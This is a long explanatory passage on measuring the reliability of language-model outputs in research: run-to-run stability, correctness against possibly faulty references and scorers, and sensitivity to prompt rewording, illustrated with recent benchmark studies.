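A data analysis requires a model to make more decisions than a multiple-choice question does. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that combined the files, marked reappointments, calculated each department's yearly reappointment rate, and tested whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander used two prompt styles (all the steps at once, or one at a time) and four temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini does not accept a temperature setting, so all of its runs used the default.

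The completed runs almost always produced files with the right columns and plausible values, but the numbers in them varied, even at a temperature of 0. The estimated slope was positive in some runs and negative in others. In most runs it was close to zero relative to its standard error, so those runs supported a human analyst's conclusion that there was no clear relationship. A few runs with the all-at-once prompt gave statistically significant estimates. The conclusion was much more stable than the numbers, but a researcher who ran the prompt only once could have got a significant result.

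The estimates fell into clusters, which Cui and Alexander attribute mainly to data preparation. The prompt didn't specify, for example, how to order tied records or what to do when an organisation's name was missing, and the choices differed between runs. Human analysts also differ in this way. In a project Cui and Alexander cite, 29 research teams analysed the same data on football referees, and 20 found a significant effect of players' skin tone on red cards while nine did not. Some of the instability therefore comes from gaps in the prompt, and a more precise prompt should reduce it. The study covers only one task and one dataset, so its rates may not apply to other analyses.

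### Whether a majority vote helps

One way to handle unstable answers is to run the prompt several times and take the most common answer. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on abstracts of biomedical articles. One task was to decide whether to recommend an article, and the other was to predict an expert's rating from 1 to 3. Eight models, each with four kinds of prompt, made 32 configurations. Each configuration judged 100 articles per task, ten times each, at temperature 0.

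Wu and colleagues measured stability with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The mean kappa was 0.885 for recommendations and 0.760 for ratings. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, it can make a model look less stable than it is. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.60 for recommendations when the prompt contained no examples. In the main test it recommended only about 6% of articles, and two runs recommending at that rate would agree 89% of the time by chance. If it recommended about the same share of these 100 articles, its runs agreed about 95% of the time.

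The majority vote was more accurate than a single run in only 6 of the 32 configurations for recommendations and 8 of the 32 for ratings. The average gain was below 0.3 percentage points in both tasks.

A majority vote favors whichever answer the model gives most often. If a model is right about an article in 70% of runs, a majority of nine runs will be right 90% of the time, but if it is right in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right 10% of the time. The gains on some articles cancel the losses on others, and voting changes nothing where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Wu and colleagues note that earlier studies did find a benefit from averaging. Averaging may help more than voting when the answers are ratings, because an article rated 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 gets 2.4 instead of 2.

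### What disagreement costs and what it reveals

Instability can make an analysis impossible to reproduce, but researchers can avoid much of this problem. If the model writes code, as it did for Cui and Alexander, the researcher can save the code and run it again without the model. If the model returns a list, the researcher can publish the list with the prompt, the model version and the date. Other people can then check the result, though they may not get it again from the same prompt.

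Disagreement between runs is also a sign of the model's uncertainty, and a temperature of 0 hides most of it. Going by the model's output alone, the biologist has more reason to spend money on a gene that appears in all ten lists than on one that appears in four. Suppose a model gives one gene a probability of 51% and another 49%. At a temperature of 0 it will nearly always return the first, just as it would if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 1, two runs would agree 50% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. A laboratory should therefore measure stability at the setting it will use if it wants repeatable output, and sample at a higher temperature if it wants to see the model's uncertainty.

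Rankings sometimes change between runs because the candidates are almost equal. In another part of their study, Zhu and Zhang had a model estimate the probability that each of four solutions to a problem was correct. The estimates typically moved by less than 0.01 between runs, yet the rankings based on them changed a great deal. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so they had no real order. Genes near the biologist's cutoff of 20 are likewise likely to swap ranks if their statistics are almost equal.

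For some tasks, the aim is to get different answers from repeated runs. A researcher who asks for hypotheses ten times and gets the same five each time gains nothing from the last nine runs. Programmers often let a model make several attempts and count the task as solved if any of them passes the tests, a measure called pass@k. This works well when attempts are quick to check. Testing a hypothesis about a gene may take months, so a biologist can use only as many different hypotheses as the laboratory can test.

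Raising the temperature makes the text more varied but doesn't necessarily produce more ideas. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0.7, almost every run of two small models produced a new text. The study measured overlap in wording, so ten paraphrases of one hypothesis would have counted as ten different outputs. A researcher who wants varied ideas has to count distinct hypotheses, which again means comparing the answers rather than their wording.

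## Correctness: whether the answer matches a reference

Correctness is agreement between a model's output and a reference, so the same output can be correct against one reference and wrong against another. A researcher can measure stability without knowing the right answer, because that only requires comparing the model's outputs with each other.

The difference can be large even when both references come from standard programs. edgeR does the same job as DESeq2 with somewhat different statistics. *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Li et al., 2022) used both programs to compare 51 patients who had not yet started an immunotherapy drug with 58 who were taking it. DESeq2 selected 144 genes and edgeR selected 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists. A model that reproduced the edgeR list perfectly would have a Jaccard index of 1.00 against edgeR and 0.08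 (36/427) against DESeq2.

### What a match shows

A reference can come from a computation, from experts or from a later outcome, and a match means something different in each case.

An answer that matches a computed reference shows that the model got the same result as a particular procedure. That is enough if the biologist only wants to filter a table, but a list that matches DESeq2's exactly can still include genes with no role in the disease, because some genes change in activity only as a side effect. For example, if a treatment kills one type of cell in a tissue, the genes typical of that cell will all appear less active, including many that have nothing to do with how the treatment works.

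A model can match the reference answer without following the correct procedure, because mistakes can cancel out. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules, and found such a case in one benchmark's reference program. The program calculated the tax owed by Alice, who has her father, Bob, as a dependant. The law grants a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left out Alice, but still reached the correct total of $4,000. Applying the same rules to a taxpayer with no dependants would have exposed the error.

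Matching an expert reference shows that those experts would accept the answer. Researchers need such references where no procedure exists for checking answers, but experts can agree and still be wrong. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, so a model that agreed perfectly with those clinicians would predict no better than they did.

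A later outcome can show whether the answer proved correct in practice. Rezapour (2026), in *Tool choice matters*, came close to this kind of test with four independent datasets of COVID-19 patients and healthy people. The study checked how well the genes selected only by edgeR, and those selected only by DESeq2, separated patients from healthy people in a dataset held back for testing. The genes selected only by edgeR did better. If DESeq2's selections had been the reference, all of those genes would have counted as mistakes.

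Even this outcome supports only a limited claim. A gene that helps to identify COVID-19 patients may be responding to the infection without affecting its course, and the test covered only one disease. Outcomes also tend to come late, and a good decision can still have a bad outcome. If a gene has a 90% chance of being a real finding, the biologist is right to follow it up, even though about one such gene in ten will turn out to be a false finding.

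### Choosing a measure

Suppose the reference contains 20 genes. Model A returns a short list with almost no mistakes, and model B returns a long list that includes almost all 20.

| Measure | A: 12 genes, 11 correct | B: 32 genes, 19 correct | Better score | What the measure hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | Tie | How close a wrong answer came |
| Jaccard index | 0.52 | 0.58 | B | Whether the errors are false leads or missed genes |
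| Precision | 0.92 | 0.59 | A | Missed genes |
| Recall | 0.55 | 0.95 | B | False leads |

Which list is better depends on what the errors cost. Suppose following up a gene costs c, a real finding is worth v, and the reference is right about which genes are real. List A is worth 11v − 12c and list B is worth 19v − 32c. B is better if 8v is more than 20c, that is, if a real finding is worth more than 2.5 times the cost of a follow-up. A laboratory with a cheap test should prefer B, while one that needs a year of work per gene may prefer A. The Jaccard index ranks B higher in both cases because it does not depend on c or v.

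Precision, recall and the Jaccard index always rank two answers the same way when the model must return exactly as many genes as the reference contains. If both lists have 20 genes and share k of them, precision and recall are both k/20 and the Jaccard index is k/(40 − k), so all three rise with k. Riasat's top-20 prompts fix the number of genes in this way, but the threshold prompts don't. Exact match suits answers that are useless unless completely right, such as a dose.

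The scorer also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a question about the tension in a rope, with the reference answer √6P/18. A model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the benchmark's automatic scorer gave it zero. Xiao and Cai found a scorer for tax questions that deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into almost $26 million. After they repaired it, three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 correct out of 96 to between 87 and 91, with the same answers and references.

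Strict matching can also reject correct short answers in ordinary language. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers that strict matching had rejected. On one benchmark of questions about images, the checking model accepted between 28% and 48% of these answers, depending on the model tested. It may have been too lenient, but it's still worth checking that rejected answers are wrong before treating them as evidence of a model's weaknesses.

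*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave every quantity in a physics question a numerical value, so that the answer became a number or a short list of numbers. This avoided much of the problem of comparing formulas written in different ways, because two correct derivations give the same number however the physicist or the model writes the formula.

### When the reference is wrong

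TheoPhysEval contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tools and web access, solved 49 of them. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

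This check covered only cases where the model and the specialist disagreed, so it could not reveal an error they had both made. They are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance when the answer is a number nobody could guess, but both could make the same natural slip. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared error somewhat more likely.

Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine six older benchmarks. Of 308 errors, the physicists attributed 194 to the questions or reference solutions, 95 to the scoring and 19 to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a widely used collection of expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

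That increase came after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. They had reviewed only the 98 questions on which every answer the model gave in a separate set of runs had been marked wrong. If the model had also scored nothing on the 86 removed questions in the main test, removing them would by itself raise the score from 47.3% to about 82%. The new score therefore describes performance on the remaining questions, and does not show that the model had solved the removed ones. Nobody checked the other 104 questions for cases where the model and the reference made the same mistake. The result on a benchmark of condensed matter theory is stronger evidence, because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

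Computed references can be wrong too, and rerunning the program won't reveal the error, because it makes the same mistake every time. In one benchmark from Xiao and Cai's audit, the task is to calculate how much tax a person owes. One line of the form requires subtracting one amount from another and entering zero if the result is negative, but the reference program left out the second step. In one case it carried forward −$1,090 instead of zero and calculated a refund of $387 for someone who owed $703. Correcting the program changed 27 of the 300 references and cut the gap between two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, from 14 cases to 4.

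A faulty reference can also give the worse model a higher score. If 10 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90, while a model that copies all the reference's mistakes scores 100. Small differences between good models therefore mean little unless the reference is more accurate than the models.

Disagreement between two references gives a lower limit on their errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to classify bioassays, which are tests of how a substance affects a biological system, from their descriptions. One task was to decide whether the test used isolated molecules, cells or whole organisms. Two curated sources, ChEMBL and BARD, gave different labels to 24 of the 236 assays labelled by both. If each assay has only one correct label, at least one source is wrong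 in each of those 24 cases, so at least one of them must be wrong on 12 or more of the 236 assays, about 5%. A perfect model would score no higher than 95% against that source. Van Weesep and colleagues call such labels "silver" rather than gold.

The models helped find some of the errors. Most of the models disagreed with ChEMBL on 43 of 1,097 assays. BARD had labels for 29 of these, and the models' answers matched BARD's labels on 17. A senior industrial curator classified 17 disputed assays, chosen mainly because the two databases agreed with each other but not with the models. The curator agreed with the models on six straight away and on six more after reading the evidence the models had cited. One database entry, assay 588769, was probably mislabelled.

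A curator who has read a model's argument is no longer an independent check on it, so the later six agreements are weaker evidence unless something else settles the question. In one case, the official definitions settled it in the models' favor. The curator had classified a test on the yeast *Candida albicans* as cell-based, as its title suggested, but the definitions count single-celled organisms as organisms. By the same definition, the models were wrong about assay 504631, which used the malaria parasite. Several models stated that the parasite is a single-celled organism and still chose "cell-based". A disagreement is a good reason to check a reference, but it doesn't show which side is right.

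### When there is no single reference

Some questions have several defensible answers because they leave something out. Ansari and colleagues found one that asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four. The author of such a question can add the missing detail or accept every defensible answer. Chandra and colleagues accepted the different conventions that models chose on two incomplete prompts. In Van Weesep and colleagues' study, the curator listed two detection methods as correct for an assay that used both.

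Other disagreements remain no matter how detailed the question is. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute joint training session, the psychiatrists independently rated each response on eight scales from 1 to 5. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The correlation for correctness, defined as agreement with clinical evidence, was 0.204, so only about a fifth of the variation in ratings came from differences between the responses.

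Low values like these can occur even when raters give similar scores, because the correlation falls when the items are alike, as it does with repeated runs. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how far models had got in recognising a user's delusions, and their intraclass correlation was 0.82 overall. For the four models that never got past the first stage, a related measure of agreement was as low as slightly below zero, even though the raters agreed most on these models. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists typically deviated by about half a point, so similarity among the responses may explain part of their result.

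Some of the disagreement between the psychiatrists was systematic. On the scale for how clearly a response stated the limits of an AI system, one psychiatrist gave a high rating only if the response explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 163 of 170 cases. Averaging the two ratings gives a 3, which corresponds to neither standard. More raters would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle which standard a model should meet. Reporting a model's agreement with each psychiatrist separately is more informative.

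Agreement also varies by type of case. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists diagnosed patients from written notes. When at least one of them diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did so in 92.4% of cases, compared with 62.8% for unspecified dementia. A model's score against a mixed set of diagnoses therefore depends partly on how many cases psychiatrists find hard to agree on.

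One panel of raters may not be interchangeable with another, even if its members agree. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a language model to rate 1,600 summaries of news articles, and compared its ratings with those of three experts and five paid crowdworkers. On four scales, the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at between 0.43 and 0.61, but with the crowdworkers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. Larger versions of the model agreed better with the experts but no better with the crowdworkers.

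Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which of 16 programs had written the summary, whereas the experts' ratings did distinguish the programs. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did. The cause of the difference between the two panels is unknown. They differed in method as well as expertise, since the experts had rated everything twice and had seen each other's scores before the second round. A report that a model "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans and how they worked.

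### Whether correctness is only agreement with an authority

If correctness depends on a reference that people choose, a sceptic can say that a "correct" answer is merely one that some authority accepts. Caban (2026) concedes part of this in *Measurement Without Validity*, writing that agreement between an automatic scorer and a human standard shows consistency with that standard, "not correctness in an absolute sense".

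But an authority can be overruled. In the physics problems, the specialists changed their solutions because they could check the calculations and find the mistakes. Their answers stood in for results that anyone with enough skill could verify. The objection is much stronger for the psychiatrists' ratings of how an AI system should describe its limits, because a high score there means only that a response meets one psychiatrist's standard.

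Researchers can report a score honestly by naming the reference, stating how often it is wrong, and claiming no more than it supports. The error rate of expert references is often unknown, and the best substitute is a measure of how well the experts agree. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, before anyone uses scores to decide whether to deploy a system. The psychiatrists' ratings had an overall alpha of 0.147. A fixed minimum can mislead when the items are very similar, so researchers should also publish the individual ratings.

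DESeq2's false discovery rate measures only false positives, not missed genes, and it may understate the false positives. Li and colleagues tested the program on data whose group labels they had shuffled, which removes any real difference between the groups, and concluded that DESeq2 and edgeR produce too many false positives in large human studies. Hejblum and colleagues dispute Li and colleagues' conclusions about other programs, but in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations* they share the concern about these two. The datasets in Li and colleagues' comparison had at least 100 samples each, while the one behind Riasat's table had 25, so it is uncertain how large the problem is in Riasat's data.

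The reference for P6 is one DESeq2 ranking, so Riasat could claim only that Gemini's perfect score shows agreement with that ranking, not that Gemini found the true answer.

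## Sensitivity: whether rewording the prompt changes the answer

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords the prompt without changing what it asks. To measure it, evaluators must decide which prompts ask the same thing, though they don't always need a reference answer. A sensitivity score can depend on that decision as much as a correctness score depends on the reference answer.

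### Which prompts ask the same thing

Suppose the biologist's prompt is "Choose the 20 genes most likely to be real findings, using both effect size and adjusted p-value." The table lists four ways to change it.

| Change | Example | Same request? | What a different list would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | An extra blank line before the table of genes | Yes | Prompt sensitivity |
| Paraphrase | "Using effect size and adjusted p-value, pick the 20 genes that are most probably genuine." | Yes | Prompt sensitivity |
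| Shift of emphasis | "Using effect size and adjusted p-value, pick the 20 most promising genes." | Arguable, since "promising" could mean likely to be real or important if real | Either |
| New criterion | "Rank the genes by effect size, and use the adjusted p-value only to break ties." | No | Responsiveness |

Riasat's P7a and P7b differ in the last of these ways. The shift of emphasis is harder to classify, and researchers who count it as a rewording will probably find more sensitivity than those who don't.

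Published studies differ on which changes count as rewording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, allow typos, stray spaces, an added persona and any other change that leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing needed to find it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, so asking for an option's number instead of its letter would not count. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, use a persona to get more original ideas, so they expect it to change the output.

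The choice can reverse a comparison between models. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded how far accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
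| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

GPT-5 appears less sensitive than Claude in tests that only add characters around the prompt, but much more sensitive in tests that only paraphrase it. The paraphrase scores also depend on the source of the paraphrases. GPT-4o generated these, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model may standardise the language and so make a question easier.

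Researchers also need to check that each paraphrase follows their rule. Many studies use a program that scores how similar two texts are, but it can give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check. They had a model write ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions, and kept a rewording only if at least two of three other models found that it and the original implied each other. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after review by two language models and a clinician.

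### A model that ignores the wording

A program that returned the same 20 genes for every prompt would have no prompt sensitivity. It would also be unresponsive, because it would return those genes even if the biologist asked for the 20 least likely to be real. Low sensitivity is therefore a merit only if the model changes its answer when the request changes, so a study needs to test both sensitivity and responsiveness.

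Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested how rewording and reordering prompts affected two small OpenAI models. Each prompt gave evidence about a simulated case whose possible states had exact, known probabilities. Dixon estimated those probabilities from the phrases the model was likely to produce. After a paraphrase, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 45 of 48 trials for one model and in all 48 for the other. When Dixon moved the evidence ahead of the definitions, the counts fell to 34 and 39, although the information was the same.

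In a smaller test of 24 trials per model, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one. The estimates moved in the right direction in 23 trials for one model and all 24 for the other. A program that always gave the same estimate would have passed every paraphrase and reordering trial and failed all of these. Dixon changed the evidence rather than the instruction, so the result doesn't show how well the models would follow a new ranking criterion. A researcher could test that with a pair of prompts whose correct answers differ.

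### Four measures

Cross-prompt agreement uses the same formulas as stability, with one answer per wording in place of one answer per run.

The answer flip rate is the share of rewordings that get a different answer from the original prompt. If a model answers B to the original and to seven of ten rewordings, and C to the other three, the flip rate is 30%. If the original had been one of the wordings that got C, the same 11 answers would give a flip rate of 80%. Cross-prompt agreement, the share of all pairs of wordings that get the same answer, is 56% in both cases (31 of 55 pairs) because it treats every wording alike. Alkaeed and colleagues also record whether any rewording changes an answer from right to wrong or the reverse. This worst-case measure suits medical uses, but it can't fall as a researcher adds rewordings, only rise or stay the same.

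The spread of accuracy is either the gap between the best and worst accuracy across wordings or the standard deviation of accuracy across them. It is the only one of the four measures that needs reference answers. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) object that it ignores how wrong answers vary. The spread is zero both for a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording and for one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

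Their own index, POSIX, compares probabilities instead of answers. Take N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, and let yⱼ be the model's response to prompt xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens. The index is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log[P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Each term in POSIX measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Suppose a model gives the single-token answer "B" to two wordings of a question, with a probability of 0.9 under one and 0.6 under the other. The flip rate is 0, but POSIX is |log(0.6/0.9)| = 0.41. POSIX can detect an effect of wording even when the answer stays the same, but computing it requires the probability of a given response to any prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

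Chatterjee and colleagues calculated the index for eight open models. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 7B scored 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template, which means the probability per token typically changed by factors of about 1.2 (e^0.16) and 3.1 (e^1.12), respectively. In open-ended tasks, paraphrases had the larger effect on most of the models. A score for one kind of rewording and task is therefore a poor guide to the score for another.

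### How answers can change while accuracy stays level

Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test correctly under one wording, and questions 4 to 10 under another. Its accuracy is 70% both times, but six of the ten answers have changed between right and wrong. The change in accuracy is the share of answers that became right minus the share that became wrong, while the share that changed is the sum of the two.

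*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 13 models, using two benchmarks of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic checks removed any that seemed to change its meaning. The researchers labelled each answer correct, incorrect or, for factual questions only, "not attempted". Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the label for the original wording differs from the most common label across all the wordings.

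Accuracy averaged over the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and always within 7.3. The mismatch rate was often much larger than this difference, reaching 23.3% for Qwen-3 0.6B on MATH-500 and 23.1% for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate ranged from 3.1% on GSM8K to 13.9% on SimpleQA.

The most striking case is Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% for both the original wording and the most common label, even though the two labels differed on 23.1% of the questions. About 5.7% of the questions went from correct to not correct, and about 5.7% went the other way. The rest of the changes were between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy but would matter to a user, since a wrong answer can do more harm than none.

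Faghih and colleagues report separately on the questions that a model first answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of these questions whose most common label was no longer "correct".

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 32.6 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

Some loss is to be expected even if no wording is better than another, because selecting the questions a model first got right favours those where the original wording happened to work. The model also gains correct answers on some questions it first got wrong, and these are to be set against the losses. The percentages can also be based on very few questions. Qwen-3 1.7B's loss rate on SimpleQA was 72.7%, but it had first answered only 11 questions correctly and lost 8 of them.

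A low mismatch rate can be misleading. Qwen-2.5 7B had a rate of only 1.8% on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids a similar mistake in measuring run-to-run variation. If a model gives fewer than two valid responses to a question, the paper treats the variation as undefined instead of zero, so that refusals aren't counted as perfect stability.

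### When rigid scoring creates the differences

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. A rigid scoring method can reject a correct answer because a new prompt led the model to express it differently. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the answers with both the usual automatic methods and a language model as judge. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer options and ignores the text the model would write. A model that would write "The answer is B" may give the bare letter "B" very little probability, so the comparison can pick the wrong option.

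On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the usual method, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Guessing among four options would give an accuracy of 0.25, so the scores for some templates evidently didn't reflect what the model knew. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues give the range as 0.17, but 12 values with a standard deviation that small can't be more than about 0.03 apart, so 0.17 is probably a misprint for 0.017.

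They also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between rankings, which is 1 if every template produces the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table compares the same models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
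| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Hua and colleagues report correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with the judge, but those include three commercial models that the usual method couldn't score. Adding clearly stronger models raises the correlation because they rank above the weaker ones whatever the template. On GPQA Diamond, the correlation for the four open models alone was 0.15 with the usual method and 0.50 with the judge, so their order still changed a good deal. On MATH, the usual method recognised equivalent formulas and did as well as the judge, so the scorer needn't be a language model.

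These results show that rigid scoring can greatly exaggerate prompt sensitivity, but they don't show that the models' answers stayed the same. For each benchmark, people also graded one model's answers to 50 questions. Across the 12 templates, the answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions and mixed on the other 27%. Seven of the 50 ARC-Challenge questions had mixed results, although Gemma 2's accuracy on the full benchmark barely moved. Hua and colleagues regard 73% as high agreement, but their data show the same pattern that Faghih and colleagues found, in which accuracy stays level while individual answers change.

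### Whether the mismatch rates survive this criticism

Faghih and colleagues largely avoid the scoring problem. Four language models judged the factual answers, and a label counted only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models. For mathematics, the scorer treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Judges can still give different labels to equivalent answers, especially near the boundary between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some mismatches on factual questions may come from the judging.

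A bigger weakness is that some of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the original questions. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If the paraphrases in the other 7.6% changed the question, even a perfect model could lose up to 7.6 percentage points when scored against the original answers. Faulty paraphrases could therefore explain all of the 4.3-point fall in GPT-4.1's average accuracy, from 94.0% to 89.7%, and the losses of between 4 and 6.5 points for most of the other models.

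Faulty paraphrases could also explain why GPT-4.1 answered every wording correctly for only 70% of GSM8K questions. With about eight paraphrases per question and 7.6% of them faulty, roughly half the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase if the faults were spread at random. The mismatch rate is less affected, because one faulty paraphrase rarely changes the most common label.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 had also accepted as equivalent. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. A large part of the strong models' apparent sensitivity in mathematics therefore seems to have come from paraphrases that were not equivalent. The evidence of real sensitivity is stronger for the weaker models and for factual questions, where annotators agreed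 with the checks on at least 96.9% of pairs.

### A study of medical prompts

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) concludes that small changes in phrasing can produce harmful medical advice. The study tested five models on questions from the medical exam benchmark MedMCQA, with 100 questions in each of three conditions. The table gives the percentage of "valid responses".

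| Model | Original wording | Medical terms replaced | Sentences restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2 | 96.1 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0 | 96.3 | 93.2 |
| BioBERT | 98.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 |

The declines are small, and it isn't clear what they measure. The study's conclusion calls these figures accuracy, but they may count valid responses, which can still name the wrong disease. An accuracy of 99% would also be surprisingly high for GPT-3.5, an old model. If the figures do count valid responses, they don't show how often rewording changed a diagnosis. Alkaeed gives one example, in which a model switched its diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to pulmonary edema after the sentence structure changed.

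The sample is small too. If 99 of 100 responses were valid in one condition and 94 of 100 in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. All five models did worse, which makes chance less likely, but they may have struggled with the same questions.

Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the questions. The study selected them by text similarity, and one of its examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Alkaeed acknowledges that similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease.

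The study with 1,761 checked rewordings, which has the same lead author, is better evidence on medical prompts. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and took the most probable of the five answer letters as each model's choice. This resembles the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise, but the answer format and the order of the options stayed the same in every version, so they can't explain the changes in the answers. Extra medical training made some models less sensitive to rewording and others more sensitive. A model's confidence did not reliably predict whether its answer would change.

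### Separating wording from run-to-run variation

A model can also change its answer even when the prompt stays the same. If two runs of the same prompt agree only 68% of the time, the answers to an original prompt and a paraphrase, each run once, would differ about 32% of the time even if the wording had no effect. To attribute the difference to the wording, a researcher needs to show that answers differ more between wordings than between runs of the same wording.

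Most of these studies lack that comparison. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings to exclude random variation, but four of their models were OpenAI's, and such settings don't guarantee identical runs on a commercial service. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variation in a model's results to changes in the prompt. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe this share as an upper bound.

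Haase and colleagues had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs per prompt. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% and repeated runs for 34%. Someone comparing two of these prompts with one run each could easily mistake random variation in the number of ideas for an effect of the prompt. Some of the prompts added instructions, such as to avoid generic ideas, so the 36% isn't a measure of prompt sensitivity.

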